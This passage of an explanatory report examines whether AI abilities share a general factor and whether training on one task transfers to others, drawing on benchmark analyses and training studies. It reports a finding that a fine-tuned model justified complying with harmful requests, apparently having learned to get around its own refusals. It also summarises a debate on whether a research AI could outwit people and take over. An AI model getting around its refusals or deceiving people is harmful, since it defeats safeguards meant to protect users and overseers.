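The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and reported both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can draw on at any moment. OpenAI says that the model "saturates" the test. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models and says it isn't claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

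The 37-point gap is, by coincidence, about as large as the one the persona made for GPT-4.5 in the Turing test. In both cases the model stayed the same and people changed what surrounded it. Whether the higher ARC score should count depends on what the harness contributes. Under Aaronson's rule that a converter must be weak, the software may help a model keep track of a long game, since a person would be allowed to take notes, but it may not contain hints about the games. Even the lower score is far above the 0.5% of six months earlier, so the choice of harness matters more for judging how completely machines have solved the test than for judging how fast they improved.

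### When the solved version was not the real task

People who believe a task is AI-complete can respond to a success by saying that the machine solved only an easy version. The historian Pamela McCorduck described how people stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Researchers call this the AI effect, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is known for summarising it as AI being whatever hasn't been done yet. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, but most people now think of them as ordinary software.

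The effect can change how people remember earlier predictions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* states that researchers didn't believe checkers, chess and Go were essential to building an intelligent agent. That may describe opinion in 2022, but Newell, Shaw and Simon had believed that chess led to the core of human thought. Hofstadter had predicted that a champion chess program would be generally intelligent.

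Still, later tests have shown that the reply is sometimes correct. After Microsoft announced that its program matched professional translators, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed professional translators the same translations as whole documents instead of single sentences. The translators clearly preferred the human versions. This is a fair standard because people read documents. In 2019, researchers photographed household objects from odd angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its back, and the accuracy of leading recognition programs fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on these photographs. Bar-Hillel had already limited his claim to fully automatic, high-quality translation in 1960, so his defenders did not add that condition later.

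Objections to the Turing test also predate GPT-4.5 by decades, so critics didn't invent them to explain away its performance. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued around 1980 that passing the test would show only surface imitation. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, considers six common criticisms, among them that passing the test teaches nothing about AI, and calls them unfair to Turing. He traces all six largely to a reinterpretation of the test by Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA.

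A contributor to a forum discussion of the result, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, wrote that nobody should call the test passed until a machine has passed under other conditions. That demand is reasonable if it comes with a definite standard, and one has existed since 2002. That year the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass by 2029. Under their rules, which neither man could change after seeing the result, three judges each interview three people and a machine for two hours apiece. A judge with two hours can set problems, return to earlier answers and look for contradictions, which few of Jones and Bergen's interrogators tried.

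The reply makes the claim untestable when nobody states the stricter standard, or when the standard is general intelligence itself. Someone may say that *real* translation requires general intelligence, and then treat every program that translates without it as proof that the text was too easy. No result could count against this position, so it can't help anyone predict when machines will translate better or what else they will then be able to do. Forecasters can use the claim only if its proponents state a standard before a machine meets it, and also state something else the machine should then be able to do with little extra work. Chollet did both in 2019. The foundation's newer versions at least fix the standard in advance, though each new version also shows that the previous one was not sufficient.

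Stricter standards can also change the task. A judge who may choose any text for translation can include the story about the girls, the boys and the number 91. If the judge may ask anything, the task is AI-complete for the same uninformative reason as Yampolskiy's version of question answering. Forecasters who care about effects on society often need to know when AI will manage the ordinary version of the task. In 2016, when Davis couldn't get online translators to produce a feminine plural "they", people were already using Google Translate for more than 100 billion words a day.

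## Do AI systems' abilities rise together?

If one general model can translate, plan and pass for a person because these tasks require some of the same abilities, models that are better at one task should usually be better at the others. Researchers have compared many models' scores on many tests, and the scores do rise together. But they would also rise together if developers had worked on all the tasks at once, so we need to look at how researchers get these results.

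### How to extract a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, *g*, to explain it. Researchers now look for a similar general factor in AI models, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

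The table gives invented scores for five models. The numbers in brackets are standardised scores, which show how many standard deviations each score is above or below the test's average.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Translation | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (−1.4) | 55 (−0.7) | 84 (0) | −0.7 |
| B | 20 (−0.7) | 60 (0) | 80 (−1.4) | −0.7 |
| C | 30 (0) | 50 (−1.4) | 82 (−0.7) | −0.7 |
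| D | 40 (0.7) | 65 (0.7) | 86 (0.7) | 0.7 |
| E | 50 (1.4) | 70 (1.4) | 88 (1.4) | 1.4 |

If the scores were not standardised, maths would dominate the result, because its scores range over 40 points and the translation scores over only eight. The correlation between two tests runs from −1 to 1, and is 1 when the scores move exactly in step. Here it is 0.7 for every pair of tests.

The next step is to find the one number per model that best reproduces all its standardised scores. The three correlations are equal here, so this number is the plain average in the last column. With real data, some tests get more weight than others.

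"Variance explained" measures how well the general scores reproduce the individual scores. The squares of the fifteen standardised scores add up to 15. If we replace each score with the model's general score, the squares add up to 12, so the general factor explains 12/15, or 80%, of the variance. The other 20% comes from A, B and C, which have the same general score even though C is the best of the three at maths, B at coding and A at translation.

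Strictly speaking, this is a principal component. Factor analysis, a related method, describes only the variation that the tests share, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those from principal component analysis.

Researchers also have to decide how many dimensions to keep. Each standardised test contributes one unit of variance, so the table contains three units, and the general factor accounts for 2.4 of them. The Kaiser rule keeps every dimension that accounts for more than one unit. It keeps only the general factor in the invented data, since the other two dimensions account for 0.3 units each. Parallel analysis keeps the dimensions that are larger than random numbers would usually produce in a table of the same size.

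### From three factors to one

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models' scores, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Kearns describes their results in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Comprehension explained the largest share of the common variance and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of adjustable parameters. The factors also correlated with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning.

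Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied a much larger group of models and found a strong general factor, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence. In the same year, Ruan and colleagues described models by a few principal components and could use these to predict how the models would do on other tasks, including tasks that require a series of actions.

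Researchers have since repeated the analysis on newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores published by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the company's scores as of July 2026. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores from technical reports and other published evaluations.

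| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Variance explained by the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% (of common variance) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% |

Zhu counts a model run at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. For comparison, the first component of human mental tests typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in scores.

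The number of factors a study finds depends partly on its rule for keeping them. Zhu mentions that another 2026 study, by Maimon and colleagues, found eight factors in 60 models and 44 tests using the Kaiser rule and a threshold for total variance. The number also depends on the choice of tests. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement between Burnell and Ilić partly to sets of tests that covered too few abilities.

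Zhu also tested whether one number per model is enough. For each of four tests based on paid work or multi-step use of software, he hid the scores and predicted them from the other eleven tests. Three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. With some prediction methods, the single factor did better. These four tests didn't form a factor of their own, so models that did well on academic questions generally did well on them too.

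Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The later group had just four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm a change. Zhu's larger and more recent sample still has a dominant first factor, so the decline may be due to which four models Krakauer happened to include.

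Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative. This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems, because once we subtract a model's average, a score above it on one test has to be balanced by scores below it on others. With five equally weighted tests, the remaining correlations average about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with postgraduate science questions, and school arithmetic with short programming problems.

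### Epoch AI's index and "Claudiness"

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts a general factor to practical use. Epoch AI combines 41 tests into one scale, judging how hard each test is by comparing models that have taken several of them. A model gets a higher score for doing well on harder tests. The scale lets readers compare an old model with a new one even if the two have never taken the same test.

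Epoch AI also reports a median correlation of 0.73 between tests, based on how each test ranks the models. The median is 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. If coding and mathematics were largely separate abilities, we might expect a bigger difference.

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explained only about half of the variance in scores, perhaps because the tests were more varied and many scores were missing and had to be estimated. The second component was only just larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

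Another figure of 0.73 is a correlation between models, not between abilities. It comes from METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared the success rates of pairs of models on about 170 tasks and found an average correlation of about 0.73. So different models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, largely because long tasks are hard for all of them. Using an earlier version of the data, Kwa and colleagues found that allowing for task length and model ability reduced the correlation from 0.71 to 0.38. Neither correlation measures whether a model that is unusually good at cybersecurity is also good at training neural networks.

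### Abilities can rise together and stay far apart

A correlation describes whether models that are better at one thing are better at another. It doesn't say how good they are at either. METR's time horizons give a better idea of this. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

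*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50%. With base-2 logarithms and METR's average β of about 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

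METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to nine existing tests from other fields, with a different calculation for self-driving. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap is a lag of nearly two years. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

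An index that tracks whether abilities rise together can miss large differences in how fast they rise. Suppose one ability's horizon doubles every four months and another's every 20 months. On a logarithmic scale, both rise in a straight line, so their correlation over time is 1. But after five years, the first horizon is about 33,000 times its original length, while the second is eight times its original length.

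The figures are rough because METR had to estimate how long people take on many of the tasks. Inaccurate mouse clicks may also explain some of the gap. OSWorld is one of the computer-use tests, and its creators attributed 75% of the failures they examined to such clicks. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, but in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still calls AI abilities "jagged" relative to people's and expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

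Haznitrama and colleagues found similar gaps within single models. In one test, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes, opening one box at a time and avoiding boxes that can't contain a token. The models could see a record of all their earlier moves. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture, and 0.99 when the same information also came as text. People's scores hardly depended on the format. Although the researchers had found a general factor that explained 75% of the variance on standard tests, some of the same strong models struggled with a simple game once it involved pictures.

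### Percentages on different tests are not a common scale

A model may score lower on one test than another only because the test is harder, so uneven scores don't by themselves show uneven abilities. Kwa and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, several sets of tasks. It got 100% on steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 58% on software tasks that take a minute to 30 hours, and 4% on machine-learning research problems that take eight hours. The model may have been worse at research than at other software work, but the difference in task length could also explain much of the gap.

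Percentages on the same test can mislead too, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A rise from 10% to 20% needn't be the same improvement as one from 80% to 90%, because the questions a model learns to answer in each case may differ in difficulty. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. Standardising the scores doesn't fix this, because it only expresses a model's position relative to the other models in the sample.

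Time horizons are easier to compare across fields because they are all measured in hours of human work. But they make sense only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR found that the length of a video made little difference to how often models answered questions about it correctly.

### Why a correlation is not a reduction

Suppose that models D and E in the invented table are newer and used ten times as much training computation as the other three. If we remove them, the correlation between every pair of tests changes from 0.7 to −0.5. The general factor came entirely from these two models being better at everything. Among the remaining models, which had similar resources, those that did better on one test tended to do worse on another.

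Computation is a common cause here, meaning that it improves both abilities without either depending on the other. Real models also differ in computation. Epoch AI warns that a test covering models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 will correlate highly with almost any other test that covers a similar range, because the old models are bad at everything. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 openly available models and found that the general factor rose steadily with model size, even after they allowed for other differences between the models.

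Several researchers have tried to remove the common cause. They calculate the score one would expect from a model's size or release date, subtract it, and analyse what is left:

| Study | What it removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Effect of scale | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Variance explained by first component | 90% | 77% |
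| Zhu | Release date | Common variance explained by first factor | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Size and date account for part of the general factor, but a good deal remains. Shared ingredients may not explain the rest, because a developer with better data or more skilled staff may beat its rivals at everything in the same month. Adjusting for size and date may also remove too much. Zhu points out that later models really are better, so subtracting the effect of date also removes part of whatever ability they share.

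Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay for each one. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries seems to be better evidence, though this training may also help with other tasks. To tell the two worlds apart, researchers need to train a model on one task and measure its progress on another.

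The choice of tests also raises the correlations. Test designers prefer tasks that are cheap to run and easy to mark, which METR notes are also the easiest to improve through reinforcement learning. Zhu left the only test with images out of his main analysis because too few models had been tested on it, and Haznitrama and colleagues found their largest gaps with images. METR's tests also leave out most of the key skills of management and nursing, which METR says are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) shows that models rank differently even on two popular tests, ARC-AGI puzzles and LMArena, which measures people's preferences among models' answers.

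Overlap between tests can create a general factor when no general ability exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection to Spearman in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test depends equally on 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so the correlation between them will be about 36/60, or 0.6. An analyst would find a strong general factor that reflected only this overlap.

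Thomson's tests share ingredients, so a correlation may well be a sign of the weaker relation between tasks. But it can't establish a reduction, because it has no direction and doesn't provide a way to convert one task into another. For example, Ho and colleagues could adapt a policy for balancing a pole into one for letting it hang, but not the reverse. If many robots attempted both tasks, the correlation between their scores would not reflect this asymmetry.

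### What a forecaster can conclude

When test scores are correlated, a new model that does unusually well on one test will probably do well on similar tests that it hasn't taken. With a correlation of 0.73, a model one standard deviation above average on the first test should be about 0.73 standard deviations above average on the second. The typical error of this prediction is √(1 − 0.73²), or 0.68 standard deviations, compared with 1 for a forecaster who knows nothing about the model. Even this strong correlation reduces the error by only about a third. The correlation of 0.48 that Kearns found after adjusting for scale reduces it by about an eighth.

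These predictions work best for models and tests like the ones in the sample. A large improvement in a model's mathematical ability is a good reason to expect it to program better, but a weaker reason to expect better driving, because driving has improved at a different rate.

The forecaster also has to assume that developers will keep improving all abilities at once. In the contingent world, Epoch AI expects abilities to keep rising together only while growth and investment let developers pay to improve each one. If money became scarce and developers kept only their most profitable projects, coding might continue to improve while other abilities stalled, and a forecast based on past correlations would miss the change.

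A general factor that explains 80% of the differences between models suggests that the dates when machines master these tasks are not independent, so forecasters who treat them as independent need a reason for doing so. It doesn't mean that 80% of the work on the remaining tasks is shared, nor does any of this evidence justify counting the tasks as one.

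## Does training on one task improve the others?

AI models may improve at several tasks together because the tasks use some of the same abilities, or only because developers worked on all of them. To find out which, researchers can take two copies of the same model, train one further on mathematics alone, and test both on programming. The copies were identical before the mathematics training, so if the trained copy programs better, extra work on programming can't be the reason. The training must have added or strengthened an ability that programming also requires. Improvement on one task caused by training on another is called transfer.

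Transfer has a direction, unlike a correlation, and researchers can compare its size with the gain from training directly on the target task. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 20,000 problems from one field, each with a long worked solution.

| Test | Before | After mathematics training | After programming training |
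|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.7% | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Programming | 37.5% | 55.1% | 66.9% |

Training on mathematics raised programming scores 60% as much as training on programming did, and training on programming raised mathematics scores 89% as much as training on mathematics did. These fractions are rough, because equal gains in score may not be equal gains in ability, but both are far from zero.

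These results don't show that either task reduces to the other. Qwen3-14B had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code before the experiment began. A system trained only on mathematics might not improve at programming with more mathematics training.

### Imitation or trial and error

Transfer from mathematics training to other tasks seemed at first to depend on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two methods of training Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems alone. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it learned from its own attempts, which were checked only against the correct answers.

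| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning improved the model's mathematics by similar amounts, but fine-tuning made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues saw the same pattern in more than 20 publicly available models, and concluded that reinforcement learning generalises while fine-tuning often makes a model forget other skills.

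Two replications from 2026 suggest that the amount of training explains much of the difference. Ren and colleagues also found weak transfer when they fine-tuned the model on each example once. When they went through the examples eight times, scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting level. Instruction-following, for example, ended at 68.9%, up from 64.2%.

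Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that the usual comparison gives reinforcement learning eight attempts at each problem but fine-tuning only one solution. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, it did as well as reinforcement learning on 12 tests outside mathematics. So tasks may require some of the same abilities even when a short experiment shows no transfer.

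### How much of the gain is new ability?

A model trained only to predict text may be able to solve a problem but not give the answer in the form that a scoring program expects. Almost any further training with a fixed answer format could fix this, and the higher score would look like transfer between tasks.

This probably accounts for part of Hou and colleagues' result. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average on their 12 other tests from 33.8 to 43.8, but nearly eight of those ten points came from three tests on which the original model had scored between 9 and 24. On one of these, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model's score rose from 9.2, about what guessing would earn, to 45.7. One of the fine-tuned versions scored only 1.1 on the same test. Random guesses in the right format would score higher, so the scoring program probably couldn't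 find an answer in most of that version's replies. On a test of Chinese exam questions, where the original model already scored 40.1, reinforcement learning added only 3.5 points.

In a similar case, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, and the model's score on a general mathematics test rose from 13% to 65%. The model gained 42 of those 52 points during an imitation stage that taught it the answer format, and the last ten from reinforcement learning.

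Training on one task can also improve reasoning on another, not just the format of answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 requests from ordinary conversations, with a second model scoring its replies. The trained model's mathematics score rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. Faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%, while correct reasoning in the wrong format fell only from 1.8% to 0.8%.

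In the same experiment, training on conversations raised the model's score on short programming problems from 58.5% to 82.3%, and training on mathematics raised it to 82.9%. Most of the gain in mathematics and programming appeared after only 1,000 conversation prompts. That is far too few to teach programming, which suggests that the training mainly helped the model use what it had already learned from text. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether programming depends on mathematics, since training on conversations improved programming about as much.

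Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested how far training in one field improves performance in others. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six fields. Mathematics, programming and science scores improved after training in almost any of the fields. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output improved much less unless the model had trained on that kind of problem. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three fields are common in the text that models learn from, so training in other fields can draw out those skills, while skills in the other three have to be learned.

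They also let the models make many attempts at each problem. If the original model eventually solves as many problems as the trained one, training has only made its successes more frequent. The original 7-billion-parameter model caught up after 64 attempts on competition mathematics, but it never caught up on zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines who lives in which house. A version trained on all six fields scored 39% on these puzzles, while two models that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1% or less. Scores that low may again partly reflect the answer format.

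So reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing ability in familiar fields and can add new ability in unfamiliar ones, at least in models of this size. It is less clear whether fine-tuning does the same. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still treats whether models learn to reason from worked solutions or only copy their form as a central question.

Researchers also disagree about which fields help which. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found that training on tables improved the prediction of programs' outputs by 14.6 percentage points, although Cheng and colleagues had found little transfer to that task. Training on mathematics improved it by only 5.0 points, and mathematics was among the fields that helped the others least. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training often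 lowered programming scores, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found. Transfer also depends on how hard the training problems are. When Cheng and colleagues used only harder mathematics problems, the model improved at competition mathematics, but its score on short programming problems was nine points lower than with the full range of difficulty. The studies started from different models, so a forecaster shouldn't rely on any one study's results.

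In 2018, joint training lowered the scores of McCann and colleagues' network on eight of its ten tasks. Cheng and colleagues later found that training on several fields at once did little harm, matching or beating single-field training on most tests. This makes it practical to build one system for many tasks, but developers still have to supply problems from each field.

### Procedures that carry over

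The best evidence about what transfers comes from Countdown, a simple arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 3, 5 and 9, a player might try 5 × 9, see that 45 is too large, go back, and find that 3 × 5 + 9 works. A written record of this search shows someone breaking down a problem, abandoning a failed attempt and checking the result, though it contains almost no mathematical knowledge.

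Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 20,000 records of this kind. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 20,000 real mathematics problems with solutions that left out the trial and error.

| Test | Before | Countdown with trial and error | Mathematics with clean solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.7% | 41.7% | 17.0% |
| Programming | 37.5% | 43.8% | 40.3% |
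| Graduate-level science | 44.1% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Questions needing broad knowledge | 61.8% | 65.4% | 69.1% |

Training on the game improved performance in competition mathematics more than training on real mathematics did. It also helped more with programming and science, but less on the test that depends most on broad knowledge. One would expect this if the model had learned a way of working rather than facts.

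However, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the records, so the smaller model may have learned the larger one's general habits as well as the game. The procedures also did little for a model that lacked the background to apply them. InternLM2.5-20B, which has more parameters than the smaller model but was initially weaker at reasoning, improved only from 1.7% to 2.3% at competition mathematics. When Ren and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on real mathematics with the trial and error included, it wrote longer answers but improved little or not at all.

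Procedures learned on one task can carry over to others where they are unwanted. Qwen3-14B complied with harmful requests more often after training on mathematics solutions that included trial and error. It justified going ahead, for example by citing an educational purpose, in 67% of its responses to such requests, compared with 6% before training. After training on solutions to the same problems without the trial and error, the figure was 31%. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, including its own refusals.

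### Taking a subject away

Researchers can also remove a subject from the training text and see which abilities disappear with it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without documents on a scientific subject that could be misused. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of test about the missing subject, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on questions about 53 other subjects, on everyday common sense and on following a passage of text.

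The filtered models did well on questions about the missing subject when the researchers included a passage that contained the answer, so they could still read and apply information they lacked. This suggests that a model can make up for missing knowledge with little extra work when somebody has written that knowledge down. But the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the passage, so the result doesn't show that a model could master a whole subject this way.

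Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content, word by word where necessary, from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest models scored around chance on medical exams but had no noticeable loss in biology, which overlaps with medicine. They predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. This gap between filtered and ordinary models grew with model size, which suggests that greater general ability did not make up for the missing knowledge.

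These results show that the surviving abilities don't depend on the removed subject. The removed subject could still depend on them, as medicine may depend on biology. The tests also mostly measured knowledge. Neither team removed a procedure, for example by deleting every text in which someone works through a problem step by step, so we don't know how much other ability the model would lose with it.

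The evidence on both sides comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and mostly from short questions with answers that are easy to check. None of these experiments tested whether training on mathematics helps a model complete a week-long research project. The habit of checking its work might help a model more on a long project, because mistakes accumulate, but success might also depend mainly on specialist knowledge that nobody has written down.

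### Robots that share data

Transfer also occurs outside language. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) combines 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot to train shared control models. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), one of these models did better than the laboratories' own methods in four of five settings with little data. Where a robot had plenty of data, the shared model did not beat one trained for that robot alone.

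A later system called CrossFormer controls 20 kinds of machine, including robot arms, quadcopters and four-legged robots. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), another survey, reports that CrossFormer matches the specialist systems for each machine. A laboratory can therefore use data from other robots in place of data it doesn't have. But matching the specialists isn't evidence that learning to fly made the system better at grasping.

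### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence. Researchers had worked on this problem for decades, some by simulating the physics and others by comparing related proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* explains that both approaches still fell far short of the accuracy of laboratory experiments.

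In a 2020 competition, entrants had to predict protein structures they hadn't seen. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that AlphaFold2 averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the standard accuracy score across 96 targets. AlphaFold2's typical error was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a chemical bond. Biologists can now look up a predicted structure for almost every known protein, and the work earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

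AlphaFold can't read a paper, choose an experiment or write a program, and nobody has an easy way to convert it into a system that can. This is partly because of how it was built. *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold* explains that its developers trained it on structures scientists had deposited in a public database and designed the network around what was known about the evolution, physics and geometry of proteins. That knowledge made the problem easier, but most of it is useless for other tasks. AlphaFold does extend to closely related tasks, such as predicting the structure of several molecules bound together.

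Deep Blue showed that a machine could master a difficult task without becoming useful for anything else, but chess had little practical importance. AlphaFold shows that the same can happen with a task that matters to science. A forecaster in 2015 who expected protein structure prediction to require a general artificial scientist would have predicted it would come later than it did. AlphaFold's success in 2020 also gave little reason to expect that machines would soon do the rest of biology. The same approach might work in other parts of biology, but each would need its own large collection of solved examples, which many scientific problems lack.

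## Do transformative capabilities depend on one core ability or on many?

AlphaFold solved an important scientific problem without having general scientific ability. Forecasters disagree about whether the remaining transformative capabilities, such as doing research from start to finish, could also arrive one at a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the most consequential ones to arrive close together because he thinks they depend on the same ability to plan. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, expects many of them to arrive earlier and separately. The economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler have given other reasons to expect a long series of separate advances. These views imply different orders of arrival, so the order in which capabilities appear can provide some evidence about who is right.

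### Red cars and blue cars

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed in a series of typed conversations whether people could build an AI that was superb at research but unable to take over the world. Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. The system would not need training on blue cars, because the patterns it learned for driving red cars would work for blue ones too. To reduce driving blue cars to driving red ones, a converter would only have to change the colour of the car in the camera image.

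Yudkowsky thinks designing advanced technology and outwitting people are related in a similar way, because both involve planning. A planner searches among possible actions for ones that lead to a chosen outcome, whether that is a working machine or a deceived opponent. Ngo asked about a planner that only works out what to do in hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky replied that if someone described the actual situation to it as a hypothetical one, it would plan for the actual world without any internal change.

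This doesn't explain why training would produce a general planner instead of a collection of narrow tricks. Yudkowsky answered that a hard problem contains many subproblems, and that training will usually find patterns that work across all of them before it finds a separate solution to each. He cited human evolution as evidence. Our brains evolved for chipping flint and scheming against rivals, yet they can also design nuclear power plants, an ability that was of no use to our ancestors. He also noted that people have no brain region specialized for designing cars in the way the visual cortex is specialized for vision.

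He claimed only that this happens by default. When Ngo summarised him as saying that a capable AI "will need to" search in a general way, he objected that very little is universally necessary, and that engineers could in principle build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. His claim is therefore weaker than a reduction as Ho and colleagues define it, which has to work for every successful policy. It would be almost as useful for forecasting, because the capabilities of the first successful system matter most.

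Yudkowsky also distinguished between hard tasks. He granted that a program might prove theorems beyond human reach by combining many memorised patterns with an outer search, as AlphaZero does in games. He argued that science is harder to separate from general planning because scientists form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments to test them. In comments on an essay by Ngo, he accepted that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, before any AI was powerful enough to destroy the world, but he did not expect the same of an AI that could design molecular machines. He added that people often propose restricted systems that are "still AGI-complete in terms of the machinery you have to build".

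### Ngo's reply

Ngo notes in his essay that AI succeeded at chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding with systems far less general than people had expected. He predicts that this pattern will continue until after AI is superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

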